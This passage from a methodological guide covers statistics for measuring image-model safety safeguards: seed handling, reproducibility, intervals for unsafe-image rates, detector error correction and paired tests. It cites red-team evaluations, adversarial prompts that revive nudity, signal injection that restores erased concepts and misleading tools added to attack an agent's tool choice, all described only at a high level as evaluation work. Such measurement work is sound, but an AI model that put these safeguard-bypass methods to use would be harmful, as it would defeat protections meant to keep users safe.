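Kil and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation three times, including the test on UnlearnDiff, a set of 142 prompts designed to make a model produce nudity again. The table shows the safety rates from their main results beside the three-run figures, with the t-interval for the three-run figures in the last column. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of an earlier method, Safe Latent Diffusion. SAFREE and SGF are other safeguards that need no retraining.

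| Method | Main result | Three runs, mean ± standard deviation | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.1 | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 56.6 to 75.4 |
| SLD-Max | 87.3 | 90.6 ± 4.4 | 79.7 to 101.5 |
| SAFREE | 87.3 | 90.7 ± 3.0 | 83.2 to 98.2 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 92.3 | 91.1 ± 2.2 | 85.6 to 96.6 |
| EBSG | 97.2 | 96.9 ± 0.9 | 94.7 to 99.1 |

In the main results, adding SGF to SAFREE seems to raise the safety rate by 5 points, but in the three-run averages the gain is only 0.4 points. The main table alone could easily suggest that SGF helps on these prompts, but the repeated runs give little evidence that it does. The evidence for EBSG's lead is stronger. On another set of prompts, P4DN, EBSG averaged 96.5% against 72.6% for SAFREE with SGF, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 3.1, a gap too large for run-to-run noise to plausibly explain. The upper limit of the interval for SLD-Max is above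 100%, which is impossible for a rate, so a symmetric interval doesn't suit rates near the end of the scale.

Kil and colleagues don't say what they changed between runs. It was most likely the generation seed, since EBSG has no edit seed and their main results use one fixed seed per prompt. The spread is consistent with this. If 142 independent images each had a 66% chance of being safe, the rate would have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and they report 3.8 for the unprotected model. Readers shouldn't have to work this out, and a note such as "three generation seeds per prompt, same prompts, same settings" would have been enough. They also didn't repeat the largest of the four nudity tests, which has 1,000 prompts.

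### Seeds that come with the benchmark

Many teams use the generation seeds supplied by their benchmark instead of choosing their own. The best-known example is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built for *Safe Latent Diffusion* from prompts that real users had given to Stable Diffusion. Each of its 4,703 prompts comes with a seed, an image size and a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image.

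Tu and colleagues say they use supplied seeds for reproducibility and fairness. Two methods tested this way are compared on the same noise, and a later team can repeat the test without having to ask for the seeds.

Using the supplied seed once gives one image per prompt. Schramowski and colleagues, who created the benchmark, drew ten per prompt, presumably as a batch from the one seed, and recorded the percentage that their detectors flagged. They labelled a prompt "hard" if at least half of its images were inappropriate. They also estimated that if a user tried 25 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the worst prompt would have an expected 96% of its images inappropriate. A team with one image per prompt cannot do either analysis, because every prompt scores either 0% or 100%.

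Using one image per prompt loses much less information about the average rate. With the invented variances above and 4,703 prompts, the standard error for one checkpoint on prompts like these is 0.7 points with one image per prompt and 0.5 with ten. A team that only wants the average can reasonably use one image per prompt, provided nobody has tuned the method to those seeds.

Tuning is the harder problem. Tu and colleagues remove the $k$ strongest components of a concept from the encoded prompt, and they chose $k$ by experimenting on I2P. NudeNet found 314 exposed body parts at $k=1$, 243 at $k=3$, 84 at $k=5$, 78 at $k=7$ and 62 at $k=9$. They chose $k=5$ and reported the same 84 detections as their main result. The bias from this choice is probably small, because the drop from 243 to 84 is too big to be luck and they rejected the settings with lower counts for hurting image quality. Still,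 they didn't measure the main result on prompts held out from tuning.

Smaller differences in the same experiments are harder to interpret. When Tu and colleagues varied the number of tokens used to represent the concept from 50 to 4,000, the number of detections ranged from 87 to 101 across the five settings, with no clear trend. If detections were independent, a count near 95 would have a standard deviation of about 10, so seeds alone could account for most of that range. Running each setting on a second set of seeds would have shown whether the order was stable.

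Using different prompts for tuning and testing may not reveal this problem if both use the same seeds. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to revive erased concepts by injecting signals into the edited model. They tune the injection strength on one type of scene and test it on another, but use the same ten seeds for both. They state that "held out" refers to the scenes, not the seeds.

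Shared seeds also make a comparison fair only if researchers regenerate the images under the same conditions. In their nudity evaluation, Tu and colleagues took the results of almost all competing methods from earlier papers. Copied totals don't show which prompts each method failed on, so nobody can pair the results image by image. The earlier papers may also have used different software and settings.

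A sensible compromise is to report two figures. The team runs the supplied seeds once, so that readers can compare the result with earlier papers. It then runs each prompt with several new seeds that it hasn't used for tuning, and bases its main claim on those results.

### When the same seed gives a different image

A seed is an input to a random number generator, so the noise it produces depends on the generator. PyTorch uses different generators on the CPU and GPU, so seed 188 produces unrelated arrays of noise on the two devices. The noise also depends on the image size, because a larger image needs a larger array, which is why I2P lists a width and height with every seed.

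Identical noise can still produce different images if the sampler or guidance scale differs. Schramowski and colleagues used the LMS sampler, while Tu and colleagues used DDIM and set the guidance scale to 7.5 instead of taking it from the benchmark, so their images can differ even for the same prompt, seed and unedited model.

Rounding can cause differences between runs even if all the settings match. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and a different card or library version may split them differently. The errors are usually tiny, but each denoising step starts from the output of the previous one, so the errors can grow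 over 50 steps. Most images will look the same, but one whose detector score is close to the cutoff may change from safe to unsafe.

The best way to measure how much this matters is to generate the images again. The team should look at the largest change as well as the average, because one result can change a lot while the average barely moves. Shi and colleagues, for example, count a concept as recovered only if its success rate is at least 0.20 higher than a random control's. If regenerating the images shifted one of those success rates by 0.10, a concept close to the threshold could change from recovered to not recovered, or the reverse.

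A regeneration check measures only how well the computation repeats. A team could reproduce every image exactly and still have an unlucky edit or an unlucky set of seeds, so the check can't replace runs with new seeds.

To let someone else repeat the experiment, the team should record:

- the generation seed of every image, whether the noise came from the CPU or the GPU, and the batch size
- the edit seed and a checksum of each edited checkpoint
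- the sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size
- the numerical precision, such as 16-bit or 32-bit
- the graphics card and the versions of PyTorch, Diffusers and the GPU driver
- the version of the detector and its cutoff

PyTorch also has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms where they exist and raises an error where they don't. It can slow generation down, and it doesn't make different GPUs produce the same output.

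Saving the starting noise is safer than relying on the seed, because anyone who loads the noise starts from the same values, whatever random number generator their software uses. For a 512 × 512 image, Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, which take up 64 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so the noise for 1,000 images fits in about 66 megabytes.

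## Estimating the rate of unsafe images

After counting the positives among its generated images, a team has to work out which true rates are compatible with that count. The examples here are 7 positives in 48 images and 0 in 48. Both come from Shi and colleagues, who tried to revive an erased concept and compared their method with a random control.

### An interval for a proportion

The usual 95% interval takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

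$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 7 in 48 this gives 14.6% ± 10.0 points, or 4.6% to 24.6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests of language models, with the standard error in parentheses next to each score. Its weakness is that it treats the observed rate as the true rate when computing the standard error. If a team finds too few unsafe images by chance, the standard error is also too small, so the interval is both too low and too narrow.

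The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate would lie within $z = 1.96$ standard errors, with the standard error computed from $p$ itself. Solving that condition for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 7 positives in 48 images, $z^2/n$ is 0.080. The centre is (0.146 + 0.040)/1.080, or 17.2%. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00260 + 0.00042)/1.080, or 10.0 points, so the interval runs from 7.2% to 27.2%. As a check on the lower end, if the true rate were 7.2%, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the observed 14.6% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate.

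In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(7, 48).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")` calculates the Wilson interval. For the team with 20 flags in 500 images, the Wilson interval is 2.6% to 6.1%, while the usual formula gives 2.3% to 5.7%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. For 7 positives in 48 images, it runs from 6.1% to 27.8%. The lower limit is the rate at which 7 or more positives would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 7 or fewer would. If the images are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

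Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well even with very few questions, and the researchers prefer it to the exact interval. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which assumes at the start that every rate is equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + \text{positives}$ and $1 + \text{negatives}$.

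Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most were far from zero. Safety researchers usually work with rates near zero, where the usual interval is less accurate. If the true rate is 4% and a team draws 48 independent images, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 96% of the time.

Miller and Bowyer et al. agree that the usual formula is fine for thousands of questions, and Bowyer et al. decline to name a minimum. But for rare events, the number of positives matters as well as the number of images. With 5 positives in 4,703 images, the usual formula gives an interval of 0.01% to 0.20%, and the Wilson formula gives 0.05% to 0.25%. The Wilson formula takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to use a simpler one.

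### When no image is unsafe

For 0 in 48, the usual formula gives 0% ± 0, which would mean the team knows the rate exactly. But if the true rate were 4%, about one in seven tests of 48 images would find no positives, and the formula would give 0% ± 0 each time. The formula also gives a lower limit below zero when a test finds one, two or three positives in 48.

A team with no positives needs only an upper limit, so a one-sided bound is natural. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no positives in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

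$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 48 images is unsafe, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 6.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for $n$ images is close to $3/n$. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives 6.3% here. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 7.4% with either the Wilson or the exact formula, so a paper should state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

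| Images, none positive | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 142 (the UnlearnDiff prompts, one image each) | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 4,703 (the I2P prompts, one image each) | 0.064% |

All four results would appear in a table as "0% unsafe", though the first is compatible with a rate almost a hundred times higher than the last. If a service makes a million images from similar requests, 60,000 of them could be unsafe even after a test result of 0 in 48. The count and the denominator therefore belong in the table, as "0/48".

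### Images that agree with each other

The formulas so far assume independent images. Suppose instead that the 48 images form six clusters, each containing eight images of one type of scene.

The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the rate. For groups of equal size $m$, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 when images in a group agree no more than images from different groups, and 1 when every group is all positive or all negative. With $m = 8$ and $r = 0.2$, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. Dividing 48 by 2.4 gives an effective sample of 20 images.

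| $r$ | Design effect for groups of eight | Effective images out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |

Using 20 instead of 48 in the Wilson formula, with the rate still at 14.6%, widens the interval from 7.2–27.2% to 5.0–35.6%. For a count of zero, the upper bound rises from 6.1% to 13.9%. A team with no positives can't estimate $r$ from its own results, because every group has the same result. It has to take a value from a similar experiment or report the bound for several values of $r$.

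Published data give some idea of a realistic $r$ when images are grouped by prompt. Friedrich and colleagues drew 16 images for each of 256 prompts, and their results imply an $r$ of roughly 0.3. The design effect would then be about 5.5, so the 4,096 images would carry about as much information as 750 independent ones.

Weng and colleagues built their standard test set from five phrasings ("An image of", "A painting of", "A picture of", "A photo of" and the bare name of the object), each with 30 seeds, for a total of 150 images per object. If $r$ were also 0.3 here, the 150 images would estimate the rate across other phrasings only as precisely as about 15 independent images. The design effect doesn't apply to a claim about these five phrasings only, because the differences between them are then part of what the team is measuring rather than a source of error.

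Real groups often differ in size, and Miller gives a formula that handles this. It adds up, for every pair of results in the same group, the product of their distances from the overall mean, and adds that total, divided by $n^2$, to the ordinary squared standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,c}-\bar y)(y_{j,c}-\bar y)}$$

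Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three language benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The correction can therefore be large or negligible, and a team has to calculate it to find out. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. This would suit image tests too, where a result could be written as "7/48 images, 6 scene types".

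When every prompt has the same number of images, the team can get nearly the same answer more easily by averaging the results for each prompt's images and treating those averages as the data. It shouldn't pool all the images and divide the standard deviation by the square root of their total number, which Miller warns against for repeated answers to one question.

Reusing generation seeds across prompts groups the images by seed as well as by prompt. Neither the design effect nor the clustered formula above accounts for both groupings. Drawing new seeds for every prompt avoids the problem.

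### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and the cluster version resamples whole groups. Suppose the seven positives fell in three of the six scene types, with counts of 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The team would then do the following:

1. Draw six scene types at random from the six, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all eight images of each type drawn, counting a type twice if it came up twice.
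3. Compute the share of positives among these 48 images.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For these counts, the interval runs from about 2% to about 30%. Resampling whole groups preserves the agreement within each group, whereas resampling the 48 images one by one would give an interval that treats them as independent.

The method uses the six observed groups to represent all the groups that the team might have chosen, and six are too few to do this well. Its variance estimate is, on average, only 5/6 of the true value, and its percentiles don't account for the uncertainty of estimating that variance from six values. A t-interval on the six group rates corrects for both problems. With a standard error of 8.2 points and a multiplier of 2.57, its upper limit is 35.6% rather than 30%, and its lower limit is below zero.

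| Method, for 7 in 48 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula, independent images | 4.6% to 24.6% |
| Wilson, independent images | 7.2% to 27.2% |
| Exact, independent images | 6.1% to 27.8% |
| Wilson, 20 effective images | 5.0% to 35.6% |
| Cluster bootstrap, six groups | 2% to 30% |
| t-interval on six group rates | below 0% to 35.6% |

If there are no positives, every resample has a rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. If all seven positives come from one scene type, a third of the resamples leave that type out and also have a rate of zero.

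Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, with few data, only a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ reached its stated coverage. The simulations favoured this model because they drew the data from the distributions it assumes. When its assumptions didn't match the data, the model generally still did at least as well as the usual formula. A team with six scene types could use that model, or report the Wilson interval with an effective sample size and state the $r$ it assumed, but testing twenty scene types would help more than any choice of formula.

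### When several seeds can go into one interval

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested language models that pick a software tool for a user's request while someone else adds misleading tools to the list. In the main experiments, a trial counted as a success only if the model chose a suitable tool in each of ten rounds. The researchers ran 200 trials with each of five seeds, pooled the 1,000 results and reported an exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. They chose the exact method because its guarantee doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation.

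They justify pooling the trials by how they sampled them. Each trial uses a newly sampled request and sequence of misleading tools, and no information passes between trials or seeds. The seed only starts the random number generator, so 5 × 200 trials are the same as 1,000 trials from one long run. If this description is accurate, the pooled bound is valid for requests and tools like those they sampled.

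The per-seed results offer a partial check. In the test with plausible but useless tools, the success rates for the five seeds were 13%, 18%, 18%, 20% and 21%, and the pooled bound was 20%. These rates have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, close to the 2.7 expected by chance from independent sets of 200 trials at 18%. In a test with tools designed to provoke refusals, the five rates lay between 69% and 71%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, where chance alone would give 3.2. Such close agreement could be luck, or the seeds could share something, such as the same list of requests. If they did, the bound would still hold for that list but would be too tight for new requests.

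The images in an experiment are often not independent. If a team runs the same 200 prompts with five generation seeds, it has 1,000 images in 200 groups of five, and an exact interval for 1,000 independent trials would be too narrow for a claim about other prompts. If the team instead uses five edit seeds and runs 200 new prompts on each edited model, the images from each model form a group. Even a small correlation within groups can matter when the groups are this large. Suppose the rate is 18% and edited models differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation $r$ is then only 0.006, but with 200 images per group the design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 450 independent ones.

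Pooling across seeds is valid when changing the seed only supplies new independent draws of everything the claim generalises over. Reporting the rate for each seed next to the pooled interval, as Yeon and colleagues do, lets readers check for differences between seeds, though five values will reveal only large ones.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

All of these intervals describe how often the detector fires, which differs from how often an image is unsafe. Two numbers connect the rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe images that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of safe images that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $\theta$, the detector flags

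$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 8% of the images from one model and 4% from another. The corrected rates are 0.05/0.82, or 6.1%, and 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. Correction therefore changes the ratio between the two models' rates from two to five. False alarms account for about 3 percentage points of each raw rate, which is most of the lower one.

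With this detector, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7% and too low when it is above. A raw rate under 3% gives a negative estimate, which the team would report as zero. A negative estimate usually means the detector is too error-prone to measure such a low rate.

The correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and these come from a calibration set of images that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how the uncertainty in those estimates carries over, for language models that grade text. The algebra is the same for an image detector. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

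$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $q_0$ is the specificity as measured on $m_0$ safe images and $q_1$ is the sensitivity as measured on $m_1$ unsafe ones. Suppose the team with 20 flags in 500 images had measured its detector on 100 safe and 100 unsafe images and found the values above. The corrected rate is 1.2% with a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 points for the raw rate. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0% to 5.4%.

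Almost four-fifths of that variance comes from the specificity estimate. Three false alarms in 100 safe images are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 8.5%, so false alarms alone might explain all 20 flags. Labelling 1,000 safe images instead of 100 would cut the standard error to 1.3 points if the measured specificity stayed the same. Labelling more unsafe images would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten images of each kind first and using the result to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between them.

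### Detectors and edited models

The correction is reliable only if the detector performs equally well on the calibration and test images. Lee and colleagues state that their estimate stays unbiased when the two sets differ. The formula shows that this can be true when the sets differ in their share of unsafe images, because sensitivity is computed only from unsafe images and specificity only from safe ones. It can't be true if the test images are harder to classify.

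Edited models may well produce images that are harder to classify. An edit might replace nudity with tight clothing, bare shoulders or distorted bodies, which a detector trained on ordinary photographs may misjudge in either direction. Suppose a team measures a specificity of 0.97 on the original model, but the specificity on the edited model is 0.99. If the raw rate is 4%, the team would report a corrected rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 3.6%, three times as high. If the specificity on the edited model is 0.95, correcting with that value gives an estimate below zero.

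*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without a reason. It recommends estimating how much the judge's accuracy differs between the models, with a confidence interval, and treating a clear difference as a sign that sharing a calibration set can't be justified. It also found that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

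An image-safety paper needs to measure its detector's sensitivity and specificity on labelled images from each edited model, using the same cutoff and detector version as in the test. A general accuracy figure for NudeNet, or for Q16 (a classifier for a wider range of inappropriate images), isn't enough, because both measures depend on the cutoff, the definition of unsafe and the images themselves.

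A team can also label a sample of the test images, which avoids assuming anything about how the detector behaves on other models. Suppose people label 220 of the 500 images, made up of all 20 flagged images and 200 chosen at random from the 480 unflagged ones. They find that 10 of the flagged images are unsafe and that the detector missed one unsafe image among the 200. At that rate, the 480 would contain about 2.4 missed images, so the estimate is 12.4 out of 500, or 2.5%. However, one miss in 200 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.8%, or about 13 images in the 480, which would make the true share in this test 4.6%.

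### Reporting human ratings

Human labels have errors too, and readers can assess them only if the paper explains how the raters worked. Yeon and colleagues explain this well in describing how they checked their automatic judge. They drew 200 outcomes, 40 from each of their five tests. Two of the authors labelled every outcome without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. They agreed on 93.5%, and a third person decided the other 13. The final human labels matched the automatic judge on 186 of the 200, with 8 false positives and 6 false negatives.

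They also report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says yes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa was 0.86, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%.

When unsafe images are rare, raw agreement makes raters look much more reliable than they are. If two raters each flag 4% of images completely at random, they agree on 92% of them, because both say "safe" most of the time. An agreement of 93.5% would then give a kappa of only about 0.15. Kappa also depends on how common unsafe images are in the sample, so values from different samples aren't directly comparable. The simplest remedy is to report how many images both raters called unsafe, how many both called safe, and how many each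 rater alone called unsafe.

Reporting "93% agreement" between people and a detector doesn't determine the detector's sensitivity or specificity. If 4% of images are unsafe, a detector that never flags anything agrees with perfect labels 96% of the time.

Yeon and colleagues used their check to see how much judge errors could affect the bound. In the test with useless tools, 1 of the 40 checked outcomes was a false positive. Applying that rate to all 1,000 trials moved the bound from 20% to 18%. This adjustment is better read as a rough sensitivity test than as a corrected result, because the rate of 1 in 40 is uncertain (exact interval 0.1% to 13%) and the adjustment leaves out the false negatives.

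A paper that uses human raters should report:

- how many raters there were, whether they were authors, and how many of them saw each image
- the definition of unsafe that they worked from, ideally with the borderline examples
- whether they knew which model made the image or what the detector had decided
- how the team chose the images, and the sampling rates if it deliberately included more flagged ones
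- the counts of agreement and disagreement before anyone resolved them, and the rule for resolving them

Majority voting among three raters, which Shi and colleagues used for 80 images, does not show how often the raters disagreed. An image that two of three raters call unsafe counts the same as one that all three do, so a rate of 10% could come from clear cases or entirely from disputed ones. Reporting the rate under both rules, "at least two of three" and "all three", shows how much of it comes from disputed images.

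## Testing whether one method is safer than another

A claim that one model is safer than another needs an interval or a test for the difference between their rates. Suppose two edited models each generate 500 images, and a detector flags 10% of the images from one and 6% from the other. The Wilson intervals, 7.7% to 12.9% and 4.2% to 8.4%, overlap, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the images are independent. Requiring the separate intervals not to overlap is too strict, because it allows for both rates being off by nearly the full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens.

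### Using the same prompts and seeds

In a paired comparison, both models get the same prompts and generation seeds, and the team looks at the difference within each unit. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in a model's images, so there is a lot of shared variation to remove. For $n$ independent units, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

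$$\operatorname{var}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of single results and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same unit. With separate prompts and seeds, $\rho$ is zero. If the true rates are 10% and 5%, 500 unpaired images per model give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If every unit that is unsafe under the better model is also unsafe under the worse one, pairing reduces the standard error to 1.0.

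*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared a tax policy with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds in an economic simulator. The estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were treated as pairs and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were treated as unpaired. The correlation between the paired results was 0.96. Results from two edited image models may be much less correlated, since each edit changes what the model does with the same noise. Pairing doesn't narrow the interval if the correlation is zero, and widens it if the correlation is negative. Even so, pairing is usually worth doing because it requires no extra images, and *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends it.

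Pairing images compares two checkpoints, but a claim about two methods needs a test that treats each edited model as one observation. One method's edits have no natural match among the other's, so an unpaired permutation test is the better choice. It shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the edited models and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Three edits of each method allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum is 0.029 with four edits of each and 0.008 with five.

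### McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes

When each image either counts as unsafe or doesn't, a paired comparison has four possible outcomes per unit. Both models fail, both succeed, only A fails, or only B fails. McNemar's test uses only the last two, called discordant pairs. If the models have equal rates, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs going one way and $c$ the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

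$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. The chance of at most one "tail" in nine tosses is 10/512, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039. In Python, `binomtest(8, 9).pvalue` from SciPy gives the same result.

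The test assumes that the pairs are independent of each other. If eight images come from one type of scene, the team may have fewer independent pairs than it counted. The p-value doesn't depend on the number of pairs that agree, although the size of the effect does. If the pairs that disagree split eight to one, the difference between the methods is 35 percentage points with 20 pairs in total but only 0.35 points with 2,000.

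The exact test is conservative with small samples because only a few p-values are possible. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) computed error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, $\binom{b+c}{b}/2^{b+c}$, from the two-sided p-value (the formula differs slightly when $b = c$). Its error rate did not exceed 5% in any of the combinations, though this isn't guaranteed in general. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting medical AI studies, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

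Choosing between the exact and mid-p versions of the test can change whether a result is statistically significant. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, 21 children had a breathing test before and after a transplant. Seven changed from normal to abnormal and one changed from abnormal to normal. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so only the mid-p value is below 0.05. A team should therefore choose the version before it sees the counts.

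### Tests for scores

When a detector gives a score instead of a yes or no, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can use the extra information. It takes the difference between the two models' scores for each unit, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the models perform equally well, the positive and negative ranks should have similar totals. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) used the test on 1,000 prompts to compare the effect of changing the seed with that of changing a style word. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, as the paper points out, but it does assume that the units are independent and that, if there is no effect, the differences are symmetric around zero.

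The Wilcoxon test can favour a method that is worse on average because it uses ranks. Suppose a new edit lowers the unsafe score on five prompts, by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and raises it by 0.30 on a sixth. The ranks total 15 in favour of the new edit and 6 against, but the average unsafe score rises by 0.017. When rare, serious failures matter, a test of the mean suits the question better.

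The sign-flip permutation test can do this. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, describes its assumption as exchangeability. If there is no effect, swapping the two models' results on any item would be equally likely, so each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The procedure is:

1. Compute the difference for each independent unit, and the mean of the differences.
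2. Flip the sign of every difference at random and recompute the mean.
3. Repeat for all $2^n$ patterns of signs, or for several thousand random ones if $n$ is large.
4. Report the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If several images share a prompt, the team should average their differences first, then flip the sign of that average. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* when they tested a way of choosing the starting noise for video generation. They used 100 prompts with five shared seeds each, averaged the five results for each prompt, and tested 100 differences rather than 500.

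Both tests can be one-sided, which usually halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion* (2026) uses one-sided Wilcoxon tests only where it specified the direction beforehand, and two-sided tests for head-to-head comparisons. This is a good rule for safety work because an edit can make a model less safe.

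### Seven against zero, and eleven against eight

The same tests apply to the counts from Shi and colleagues. An intervention brought back an erased concept, cats, in 7 of 48 images, and the random control brought it back in 0 of 48.

| | Control: cat | Control: no cat |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: cat | 0 | 7 |
| Intervention: no cat | 0 | 41 |

The control had no positives, so all seven must be discordant, which gives an exact p-value of 2/2⁷, or 0.016. The difference is 14.6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 4.6 to 24.6. Both calculations treat the 48 images as independent.

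If images of the same scene type tend to agree, the six scene types supply only six independent differences. The signs of those differences can form 64 patterns. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The counts could produce that value only if every scene type had at least one of the seven cats, because flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing. If the cats appeared in only three scene types, the p-value would be 2/8, or 0.25. Shi and colleagues give the total but not the count for each scene, so readers can't calculate the actual value.

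The detector scores are more informative. The intervention raised the average by 0.113 more than the control did, with an interval of 0.047 to 0.195 from resampling the six scenes. Converting this roughly to a t-interval, to allow for the small number of groups, gives 0.01 to 0.22, which still narrowly excludes zero. The evidence that the intervention affected cat scores is therefore reasonably good.

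The second experiment tried to revive the English springer, a dog breed, in the image model FLUX.1-schnell. Out of 48 units per condition, the detector counted 11 positives with the intervention and 8 with the control. These totals don't show how many units were positive under both conditions, so we can't calculate the number of discordant pairs from them.

| Units positive in both | Discordant pairs | Exact p-value |
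|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 against 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 4 against 1 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 5 against 2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 11 against 8 | 0.65 |

The exact p-value is at least 0.25 whatever the overlap, and the mid-p value is at least 0.125. But the average score rose by 0.0345 more than with the control, and the published 95% interval (0.0128 to 0.0662) excludes zero.

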